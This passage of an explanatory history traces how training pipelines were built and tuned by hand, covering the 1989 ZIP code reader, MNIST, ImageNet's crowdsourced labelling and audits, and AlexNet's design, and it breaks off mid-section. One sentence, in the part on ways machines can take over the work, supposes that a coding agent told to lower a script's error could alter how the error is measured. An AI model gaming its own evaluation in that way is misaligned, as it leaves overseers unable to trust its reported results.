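# How people built and tuned AI training pipelines by hand, and how models came to help build their successors

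## The parts of a training pipeline, shown on the 1989 ZIP code reader

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer sets the weights by working through examples and adjusting them a little as it goes, and the resulting program is called a trained model. A training pipeline is the whole sequence of steps that turns data and a network design into a trained model. Most of these steps require decisions. Someone has to collect and label the examples, choose the number of layers and how they connect, choose how large each adjustment should be, and judge whether the result is good enough to use. For most of the history of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers, people made these decisions by trial and error. From the mid-2010s, search programs took over some of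 them. Language models later took over others, and by 2026 models were helping to build their own successors.

Learning once made up a much smaller share of the work. A typical image recognition system had a feature extractor, code that reduced each image to a short list of measurements, and a classifier that learned from examples which measurements went with which answer. People wrote the feature extractor by hand. According to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), this took most of the design effort, and engineers had to start again with every new problem. Hand-made extractors such as SIFT, SURF and HOG dominated computer vision until 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat them, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Researchers often published papers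 that introduced a new set of features and reported the improvement. Computers had been fitting classifiers since the 1950s. According to *AutonoML*, a review of the field by Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), this was novel enough then to give machine learning its name, but much of the surrounding workflow was still manual more than sixty years later.

In the late 1980s, a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey worked on a reader for the handwritten ZIP codes (postal codes) on US mail. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes an early version that combined classical techniques with neural-network methods. People had laboriously worked out the numbers in its first stages by hand. A year later, in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) let the computer learn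 those numbers too. One network now did everything from the scaled image to the final answer. It performed slightly better than its predecessor, with much less specific knowledge about digits built in, and it is small enough that we can examine every part of it.

### The data

The group had 9,298 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Many people had written them, with all sorts of pens and very different amounts of care. The group used 7,291 digits for training and kept 2,007 for testing. Each example had an image and a label, the digit the image was supposed to show.

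Before the network received anything, contractors of the Postal Service located the ZIP code on the envelope and separated each digit from its neighbours, which LeCun and colleagues called a very hard task in itself. A fixed formula then shrank each digit from about 40 by 60 pixels to 16 by 16 and turned its shades of grey into numbers between −1 and 1. None of these steps involved the network's weights, but most of the finished network's mistakes came from digits that the earlier steps had cut apart wrongly. In a second paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues attributed about half of a closely related network's errors to faulty cutting and another quarter to wrong labels, and better weights would have done little about either.

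### The architecture, and what the designers saved

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number (the bias), and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within bounds. The layers, their sizes and how they connect make up the network's architecture. The ZIP code reader had 256 inputs, one per pixel, followed by three hidden layers named H1, H2 and H3, and ten output units, one for each digit. The network's answer was the digit whose output unit had the highest value.

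H1 has 768 units. In the simplest design, every unit would take input from every pixel, so this layer alone would need 768 × 256 weights and 768 biases, or 197,376 adjustable numbers, for a training set of 7,291 digits. The group reduced this number in two steps.

The designers first limited each unit to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because earlier work on vision had shown that it helps to detect small local features and combine them later. Each unit therefore has 26 connections, 25 for its inputs and one for its bias, and the layer's 768 units have 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections.

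Units in this layer also share weights. The 768 units form 12 groups of 64, and each group is an 8 by 8 grid laid over the image. Neighbouring patches sit two pixels apart, which is why a 16 by 16 image gives an 8 by 8 grid. All 64 units in a group use the same 25 weights, because a feature worth detecting in one part of the image is probably worth detecting in others. Each group, called a feature map, therefore applies one small detector across the whole image, an operation called a convolution. Twelve maps need 12 × 25 = 300 weights. Each unit has its own bias, which adds 768, so the layer's 19,968 connections depend on only 1,068 free parameters.

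Training set the values of those 1,068 numbers. People had fixed how many there were and which connections each one governed. The same bookkeeping works for the whole network:

| Layer | Units | Inputs to each unit | Connections | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 768 (12 maps, 8 by 8) | 25 pixels and a bias | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| H2 | 192 (12 maps, 4 by 4) | 200 units of H1 and a bias | 38,592 | 2,592 |
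| H3 | 30 | 192 units of H2 and a bias | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 30 units of H3 and a bias | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 64,660 | 9,760 |

More than half of the free parameters sit in H3, the one hidden layer that the group left fully connected.

The case for having few parameters is statistical. A network with a lot of freedom can fit the training digits closely and still do badly on new ones. In their 1998 paper LeCun and colleagues gave an approximate rule for the size of that gap:

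test error − training error ≈ k · (h / P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h is a measure of the network's capacity (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), α lies between 0.5 and 1, and k is a constant. The gap shrinks with more data or less capacity. But a network with too little capacity cannot fit even the training digits, so the designer has to look for an intermediate capacity.

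For comparison, the 1989 group also trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 40 units and 10,690 connections, each with its own weight. It had slightly more free parameters than the final design, which had 9,760, but it misread 8.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the final design. This suggests that where people placed the parameters affected accuracy, though the networks also differed in depth, which may explain some of the gap.

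### Which map feeds which

Each map in H2 takes input from 8 of the 12 maps in H1, with a 5 by 5 patch from each, which makes the 200 inputs in the table. The design principles did not determine which 8 to use. LeCun and colleagues chose them by a scheme that, they wrote, "will not be described here", so anyone rebuilding the network has to guess.

Related networks show what such a scheme looked like. In the group's second paper, 4 maps feed 12, and a small published table assigns one or two source maps to each of the 12. LeNet-5, the best-known descendant of the ZIP code reader, has 6 maps feeding 16. Its first six receiving maps each take three neighbouring source maps, the next six take four neighbouring ones, three more take four that are not all neighbours, and the last takes all six. LeCun and colleagues gave two reasons for not connecting every map to every other. Partial connection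 kept the number of connections within reasonable bounds, and it gave the maps different inputs, which forced them to extract different features that the designers hoped would complement one another. With 25 weights per source map and one bias per receiving map, the scheme needs 1,516 parameters, while full connection would need 2,416. These reasons justify using some scheme of this sort but not this particular one, and a different designer would have drawn a different table.

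Even this early, a program had some influence on the design. The network in the second paper has 2,578 free parameters, about a quarter of the larger network's 9,760. Le Cun and colleagues made it smaller with Optimal Brain Damage, a technique that estimates how much removing each weight would raise the loss, then removes the weights that would raise it least. The smaller network had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits to get 1% error on the rest, compared with 12.1% for the larger one.

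### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network is. The group set a high target value for the output unit of the correct digit and a low one for the other nine. For the loss, it used the mean squared error, which squares the difference between each output and its target and averages the results over all outputs and examples.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight w the computer works out how the loss E would change if w changed slightly, a quantity called the gradient, and then moves w in the direction that lowers E:

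new w = old w − ε × ∂E/∂w

The factor ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a unit with a single input of 0.5, a weight of 0.2, no bias, no curve and a target of 1 has an output of 0.1 and a loss of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. The gradient is 2 × (0.1 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.29 and the loss falls to about 0.73. With a learning rate of 5, the weight jumps to 4.7, the output overshoots to 2.35, and the loss more than doubles to about 1.82. Too small a learning rate makes training very slow.

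A real network has thousands of weights in several layers. Backpropagation, the method in the paper's title, computes all their gradients efficiently by starting from the error at the output and working backwards one layer at a time. When many connections share one weight, the computer adds their gradients.

LeCun and colleagues adjusted the weights after each digit instead of after a full pass through the training set. They found this method, stochastic gradient descent, much faster on large datasets with many similar examples. They combined it with a version of Newton's method, which scales the steps using an estimate of how sharply the loss curves. They liked this algorithm because it converged reliably without much adjustment of the settings, though they did not expect it to speed up learning by much.

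### Hyperparameters and validation

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed outside the learning. Other hyperparameters include the number of feature maps (12), the patch size (5 by 5), the number of units in H3 (30), the range of the random starting weights and the number of passes through the data. Gradient descent cannot choose most of these. The number of feature maps, for example, must be a whole number, so the loss has no slope to follow. People tune such settings by hand instead. They train a network, look at the error, change something and train again.

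The 1989 paper records only a little of this trial and error. The group tried networks with fewer feature maps, which did worse, and several fully connected ones, which did much worse. One training run made 23 passes through the 7,291 digits, or 167,693 presentations, and took three days on a Sun workstation. That was quick for the time; a speech network with fewer than a third as many connections had needed 18 days on a mini-supercomputer. Even so, one machine could test only about ten ideas in a month.

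Comparing settings fairly requires separate sets of data. Kedziora and colleagues distinguish training data, which sets the weights, validation data, which people or programs use to compare hyperparameters, and test data, used to judge the finished model. The three must not overlap. If a team tries twenty designs and keeps the one with the best score on the test digits, part of that score is luck with those particular digits, and the network will probably do a little worse on the next batch of mail.

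The Bell Labs group split its digits into a training set and a test set, with no validation set. It measured the error on both sets after every pass, and it reported using the test set to choose the threshold for rejecting doubtful digits. At the end of training, the network misread 10 of the 7,291 training digits (0.14%) and 102 of the 2,007 test digits (5.0%). Because there was no validation set, the 5.0% may somewhat understate the true error rate, but the paper gives no way to estimate by how much.

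### The same network in 2022

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, rebuilt the network with modern software to see how much of that 5.0% came from choices that people could have made better. He had to guess at several details, including the connections between H1 and H2 and the exact range of the starting weights. He also believed that the original digits had been lost, so he drew the same number of examples from MNIST, a later collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The copy misread 4.09% of its test digits.

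Karpathy then changed one part of the pipeline after another and kept each change as he went on:

| Change | Test error |
|---|---|
| The 1989 design, rebuilt | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability given to the right digit | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the training images by up to one pixel; 60 passes | 2.19% |
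| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler curve in each unit; 80 passes | 1.59% |

With the new loss, the network made no errors on its training digits but did worse on new ones, a condition called overfitting. Karpathy used the random shifts and dropout to counter this. Altogether, his changes removed about 60% of the errors without making the network slower to use, although training on the 1989 machine would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. More data also helped. With 50,000 training digits and more passes, the old design reached an error rate of 2.74% and the improved one reached 1.25%.

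The figures from 1989 and 2022 can't be compared directly because the digits were different. The original data may survive. Stanford University distributes a set from the AT&T group with the same split of 7,291 and 2,007, and describes the test set as notoriously difficult and a 2.5% error rate as excellent. (According to a note on a copy at Florida State University, somebody had straightened slanted digits, a step that the 1989 paper does not mention.) Karpathy also checked the test error after every change, as the 1989 group had done after every pass, so his last figures probably benefit from some luck. Comparing his own runs with each other is sounder, and across them the error fell from 4.09% to 1.59%. A computer found the weights in every run, but the improvement came from Karpathy's decisions about the loss, the step size, the treatment of the images and the length of training, which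 drew on three decades of other people's experience.

### LeNet-5 and MNIST

The work at Bell Labs continued for most of a decade. As computers became faster and collections of digits grew, the ZIP code networks became too small to make good use of the data. LeCun and colleagues ran a series of experiments and studied which digits the networks got wrong, which led them to LeNet-4 and then LeNet-5. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 free parameters and became the core of a system that read millions of bank cheques a month. The researchers note that nobody considered a network of that size in 1989, because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than anyone had.

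People made many of the decisions in LeNet-5 by hand. They drew the target pattern for each character as a small picture on a 7 by 12 grid, so the layer before the output has 84 units, one for each square. They also lowered the learning rate on a fixed schedule over 20 passes. It started at 0.0005 and dropped to 0.0002 after two passes, to 0.0001 after five, to 0.00005 after eight and to 0.00001 after twelve. Training took two to three days, about as long as in 1989, because the networks had grown as computers got faster. The test error was 0.95%. It fell to 0.8% when the group added 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits, which an ordinary program had made by randomly shifting, stretching and slanting the originals.

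Preparing the data took just as much judgment. The US standards agency NIST had published two collections of handwritten digits, one from Census Bureau employees, meant for training, and one from high-school students, meant for testing. The students' writing was much harder to read, so a system could do badly on the test for reasons that had little to do with its design. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, a 2025 paper, describes an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations that encountered this difference. LeCun and his colleagues mixed the two sources to make MNIST, short for modified NIST. They put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of another 250 into the test set, so that no student's handwriting appeared in both, and filled the rest of each set with digits from the Census employees. The training set had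 60,000 digits, and they cut the test set to 10,000. The other 50,000 test digits have since been lost, according to Chhavi Yadav, who set out to trace each MNIST digit back to its writer.

### Five ways for the work to leave human hands

By the 1990s, a computer set the weights and people did nearly everything else. Machines can take over that other work in five ways, and the cases from ImageNet to the AI companies of 2026 are easiest to compare by which of the five occurred in each.

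An ordinary program can search over settings. People list the values it may try, which make up its search space. The program trains a network for each combination, or for a sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest validation error. The search needs computing time but no intelligence. For the ZIP code reader, three values each for the number of maps, the size of the patch and the width of H3 would have made 27 combinations. At three days per run, one workstation would have needed 81 days to try them all, so choosing settings by judgment was faster.

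A model can make or filter the training data. In an early case, described in the 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues combined three copies of LeNet-4. They trained the first copy in the usual way, then used it to select examples for the second, half of them digits it had read correctly and half digits it had misread. They trained the third on digits over which the first two disagreed. Together the three had an error rate of 0.7%, the lowest in the paper. The distorted digits used to train LeNet-5 are not an example of this, because the program that made them was not a trained model.

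A model can rate outputs. The ZIP code reader didn't need this, because the labels showed whether its answers were right. But a summary or a conversational reply has no single correct version, so someone has to judge which of two attempts is better. People can do this at first. A model trained on their judgments can then take over and make far more comparisons than anyone could pay people to make.

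A model can write code and run experiments towards a goal set by a human, who still decides what counts as success. An agent, meaning a language model that runs code and uses tools over many steps, could do work like Karpathy's exercise. Given the training script and told to lower the error, it could edit the script, run it, read the result and try something else. A search program can only try the settings on its list, whereas an agent can change anything in the code, such as the loss, the preparation of the images or, if nobody prevents it, the way the script measures the error.

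Finally, a model can choose the goal. Even the ZIP code reader involved this choice. LeCun and colleagues argued that a user cares less about the raw error rate than about how many digits the machine must hand back to a person to reach a given accuracy, and a team that aims at the second number may well build a different network. A model that took over this part would have to decide which problem is worth working on and what counts as a good result. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better successors, which in turn develop better ones. Some writers reserve the term for the case where no human takes part, even in choosing the goal.

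## How people collected and labelled ImageNet

The ZIP code reader learned from 7,291 digits in ten categories. ImageNet, which a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building at Princeton University in 2007, contains more than 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. People chose the categories and planned the image searches, and about 49,000 paid workers checked the results one by one. In 2012 a neural network trained on part of the collection won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon turned to deep learning.

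### Why colleagues doubted the project

Li and Krishna (2022) recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that most computer vision researchers in the early 2000s worked on models and paid little attention to data. The most popular dataset for object recognition covered only 20 kinds of object. Li thought even the best model would fail on new pictures if its training examples did not reflect the variety of the real world. Before ImageNet, she had built a smaller collection, Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had checked the images herself over a few months.

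Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor warned Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Other colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from so many images. Some asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one object well. Li applied for federal grants and, by her own account, won none.

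There was also the amount of labour. In slides titled *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) worked it out for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image, and a speed of two images per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years

That is how long the work would take one person working without sleep. Li concluded on her slide that no graduate student would want to do the project.

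The team first tried paying undergraduates, who were far too slow. It then considered having vision algorithms pick out the photographs and people correct the results. It dropped this plan because, according to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a dataset generated by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time. This argument holds only as long as people are better at the task than programs, which they plainly were in 2008. Amazon Mechanical Turk made the project possible. On this website, launched in 2005, employers posted small tasks and people around the world did them, usually for a few cents each.

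### From dictionary entries to candidate photographs

The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each entry, called a synset (short for synonym set), holds all the words for one concept, so "German shepherd" and "Alsatian" share an entry. The entries form a hierarchy in which a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to mammal. WordNet had around 80,000 noun synsets. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 images each, or about 50 million in total.

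Because the team used WordNet, it did not have to draw up its own list of categories, and the different senses of a word such as "bank" were already separate. ImageNet also inherited whatever WordNet's compilers had put in.

To find candidate images, the team entered each category's WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team created more queries by adding a word from the parent category whenever that word also appeared in the category's definition. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using versions of WordNet in those languages. After a program removed duplicates, the average category had over 10,000 candidates.

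Most of these candidates were wrong. According to Li's slides, the average share of correct images in the mammal part of the hierarchy was 26%. The share was 74% for Burmese cats, 4% for walruses, and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. The makers of an earlier dataset, TinyImages, had collected 80 million small pictures without checking them. Deng and colleagues tested whether checking helped. They had a simple program identify 16 kinds of animals by finding the most similar images in the collection, once among the raw candidates and once among the images that workers had approved. The program did better with the approved images.

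### How the vote worked

Each worker saw a set of candidate images with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the images that contained the object. Some workers skipped the definition, which could lead to wrong labels because WordNet includes rare senses of common words. For example, "keyboard" can mean a holder with hooks for keys, and "box" can mean a marked area on a baseball field. The team therefore added a short quiz on the definition.

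Even careful workers disagreed. Deng and colleagues give an example in which six workers judged whether each of three photographs showed a Burmese cat. All six said yes to one photograph, four to another and three to the last. If every image got the same number of votes, the team would pay for needless votes on easy categories or collect too few on hard ones.

So the number of votes varied. For each category, the team took a random sample of candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each. From these votes a program built a confidence table, which gave the probability that an image was good after any combination of yes and no votes. For the remaining candidates, workers kept voting until the confidence reached a fixed threshold. Deng and colleagues published these values for two categories:

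| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

They did not publish the threshold, but suppose it was 0.90. In the table, a photograph in the "cat" category has a confidence of 0.85 after one yes vote and 0.97 after two, so it would be accepted after the second. A photograph in the "Burmese cat" category reaches only 0.83 after two yes votes and would need a third. If the third worker says no, the confidence drops to 0.68 and more workers would have to vote. A second yes multiplies the odds that the image is good by almost six for "cat", but only by about two for "Burmese cat", because many people cannot tell the breed from others.

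However, the standard for a good image seems to have been agreement among the workers who voted on the first sample. If most people mistook one breed for another, the table would treat the mistake as correct.

Deng and colleagues checked the labels by having a separate group of people review the images in 80 randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles. On average, 99.7% of the labels were right.

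Labelling began in July 2008. The collection had 3 million images by that December and 11 million by April 2010, and it eventually reached 14,197,122, well short of the planned 50 million. The 49,000 workers came from 167 countries and went through more than 160 million candidate images, of which roughly one in eleven ended up in ImageNet. As a rough estimate, two votes on every candidate would have taken over 100,000 hours at 50 images a minute, a speed reported for the average worker. That is more than 50 years of full-time work for one person, or an average of about two hours per worker.

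### The 1,000-class contest set

The 2009 conference gave ImageNet a poster session instead of a talk, and the dataset attracted little attention. To change this, Li's team started a yearly contest in 2010. The full collection was too unwieldy to give to dozens of entrants, so the organisers made a smaller set with 1,000 categories. When researchers report a result "on ImageNet", they usually mean this smaller set.

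*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the categories. In the first year they drew them at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. No category could contain another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky". In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, partly because programs now also had to locate the object, and a scene such as "New Zealand beach" has no clear object to draw a box around. In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to make the task harder, bringing the total to 120 breeds. The list has stayed the same since, so a network trained on the standard ImageNet set learns to tell many dog breeds apart.

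From 2012 the contest set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The training images came from the main collection, and the organisers gathered new images for validation and testing by the same method. They kept the test labels secret, so researchers outside the contest came to use the validation set as their test set, and later auditors examined that set.

### What the audits found

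Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found five wrong labels, which agrees with the earlier figure of 99.7% correct. Later auditors found many more errors, mainly because they judged the labels by a stricter standard.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained network to find suspicious labels. For each image, they compared the probability the network gave to the existing label with the highest probability it gave to any other category. An image labelled "cheetah" would be suspicious if the network gave 5% to cheetah and 90% to tiger. This method picked out 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each one beside example pictures of both categories, and said whether it showed the labelled category, the network's alternative,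 both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

By this rule, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 5.8% of the whole set, though not all of them were plain mistakes. In 1,428 cases most workers chose the network's label instead, and in 293 most saw neither object. In 597 cases both labels fitted, and in the other 598 the workers reached no majority. The first two groups make up 3.4% of the set, about ten times the rate Russakovsky and colleagues had found. The total could be too low, since nobody checked the 44,560 images the network had not flagged. It could also be too high for animals, because workers without expert knowledge may reject a correct breed.

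Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known datasets. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had the lowest rate, with 15 errors in 10,000 test images. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the models they compared. On the mislabelled images, however, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the right labels less often, because they had learned to reproduce the labellers' regular mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if such images became just 6% more common, a network with 18 layers would beat a similar one with 50 on the corrected labels. A team that chooses a model by its score on a carelessly labelled test set may therefore choose the wrong one.

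In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) thought the problem was the question workers had been asked. The original workers considered one category at a time, so they could accept a picture of a school bus as a "passenger car" if nobody mentioned school buses. ImageNet also allows only one label per image, although many photographs show several objects. A few of its categories are near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

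They therefore relabelled the validation set, using models to suggest the answers:

- Five experts labelled 256 images as a reference. The researchers used these to choose six models, out of 19, whose combined suggestions included about 97% of the correct labels.
- Where all the models agreed with the old label, it stayed. This left 24,889 images for people to examine.
- Five workers looked at each of these images with up to eight suggested labels at once, and answered yes, no or maybe for every label.
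- A statistical method estimated how reliable each worker was and weighted the answers accordingly. For animals, the old label counted as a sixth vote, because the original labelling had drawn on expert websites.

The researchers ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. About 29% of the relabelled images showed several objects or belonged to a category that nearly duplicated another.

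Beyer and colleagues then scored existing models on the new labels. Among the weaker half of the models, a gain of one percentage point on the old labels went with a gain of about 0.86 on the new ones. Among the stronger half it was 0.51, which means much of the recent progress came from fitting quirks of the original labelling. For example, most photographs of desktop computers also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a program choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time, apparently because they had learned which label the original procedure tended to produce.

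By 2020 the best models' predictions also matched the new labels more often than the old human labels did. Li's team had rejected machine labelling because machines were worse than people at it, but that reason no longer held for this task. Models proposed the new labels, and people checked them for only half of the images. This saved a lot of work, but mistakes that the models had learned from ImageNet's original labels could survive the relabelling.

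An older audit, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), tested whether the whole procedure could be repeated. Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original process as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11% to 14% lower on the new set. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the idea that years of testing on the same images had produced models adapted to them, since the newer models had had the most opportunity to adapt. According to Beyer and colleagues, later work traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had introduced by accident. If so, scores on two hand-labelled sets are hard to compare even when both teams carefully follow the same process, because the sets can still differ in difficulty.

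### The "person" categories

All these audits took the categories as given, but in 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised the categories themselves. They examined ImageNet from its hierarchy down to single labels and argued that every level was biased. The bias was clearest in the categories for people. WordNet's compilers had recorded the words that English speakers use for one another, including insults, and ImageNet's builders had then collected photographs to illustrate them.

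The voting rule did little to stop workers from labelling strangers by stereotype. When workers could not agree on any image for a category, Deng and colleagues took this to mean that pictures could not easily illustrate it. But workers may well agree on a stereotype, and a stranger's photograph then passes the vote. The check that found 99.7% of labels correct covered only mammals and vehicles.

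ImageNet's maintainers reviewed the 2,832 categories under "person" and judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive. They found that 1,081 of the other 1,239 described something a photograph cannot really show, which left 158. They suspended downloads of the full collection during the review, and in 2021 they removed 2,702 of the person categories. The contest set was much less affected, since only three of its 1,000 categories describe people, but faces appear in the background of many other pictures. The maintainers found at least one face in 243,198 images, 17% of the set, and blurred the faces. Networks trained on the blurred images were almost as accurate as those trained on the originals.

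The maintainers could correct this because anyone could look through the categories. But the correction took about ten years, and by then researchers all over the world had trained models on the data.

### The people who did the labelling

The 2009 paper has six authors. It thanks three colleagues by name, along with the anonymous reviewers, and calls the people who labelled the images "users". Li and Deng's 2017 slides listed "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers" last among the contributors. Li had already raised the question of exploitation in her 2010 slides, and responded with survey charts of who the workers were. One chart marked a typical Stanford graduate student's income for comparison.

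Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes the platform from a worker's perspective. She began working there full-time in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and later became an organiser for the workers. She writes that the work was typically underpaid, that employers rejected finished work in bulk, and that faulty algorithms suspended workers' accounts. In her view, the people whose labour made automation possible are the least visible in the system. Her account covers the platform in general, and ImageNet's workers may have fared better or worse. One estimate from 2013 put pay at about a dollar an hour, while several others fall between $5 and $9. Most workers treated the work as a side job.

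Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. Developers who need human judgments now tend to hire vetted experts through specialised firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, who found that as many as 46% of the platform's workers used AI models to complete their tasks. Models were therefore doing some of the labelling, though the people paying for it had not chosen to use them.

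## How AlexNet and ResNet were designed and tuned by hand

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, like the ZIP code reader. But it had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. One of its designers spent a year changing its settings by hand before it won.

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, designed AlexNet with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Hsu (2025) tells the story in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a fast program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards (GPUs), which were built for 3D games and do many multiplications at once.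 He ran it on a computer with two GPUs in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Few vision researchers expected this to work. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that most researchers in the field thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. The field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design such a system.

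### The layers of AlexNet

AlexNet takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, and has eight layers with weights. The last column of this table follows from the paper's filter sizes (filters are the small detectors in the convolutional layers):

| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,944 |
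| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,456 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,120 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,936 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,624 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| Output | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |

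In the first layer, each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. The number of positions along one side of the image is therefore

(image width − filter width) / step + 1 = (224 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 54.25

which is not a whole number. Krizhevsky and colleagues put the number of units in this layer at 290,400, which equals 55 × 55 × 96, so the grid must have 55 positions per side. An image 227 pixels wide would give exactly that. The simplified AlexNet in Dive into Deep Learning has 54 positions instead. The original code can settle such questions, because a program has to fix every size exactly.

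Each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and one bias, so the 96 filters have 96 × 364 = 34,944 adjustable numbers. Because of weight sharing, the network uses these numbers for about 106 million connections. The five convolutional layers together hold less than 4% of the network's parameters, while the first fully connected layer holds about 62%. But when the group removed any one of the middle layers, the network got about 2% more images wrong.

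### What the graphics cards forced

Each of Krizhevsky's two GTX 580 cards had 3 GB of memory, too little for the network the group wanted to train, so the group put half of the filters on each card. To save time, they had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer take input from all of the second layer's maps, but those in the second, fourth and fifth layers use only the maps on their own card. The second layer's filters are therefore 48 maps deep, although the first layer produces 96 maps.

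The designers of the ZIP code reader had also left out connections between maps, but in AlexNet the gaps follow the boundary between two pieces of hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose where the cards would communicate by trial, adjusting the pattern until communication took an acceptable share of the computing. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-card version with half as many filters in most layers. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable answers. Top-1 error counts only the first answer.)

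The split also had an unplanned effect. In every run, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mainly to colour, while those on the other responded little to it.

Time was the other limit. The S-shaped curve in older networks is nearly flat at both ends, so the gradient there is close to zero and learning is slow. AlexNet's units instead used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Nair and Hinton had described in 2010:

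f(x) = max(0, x)

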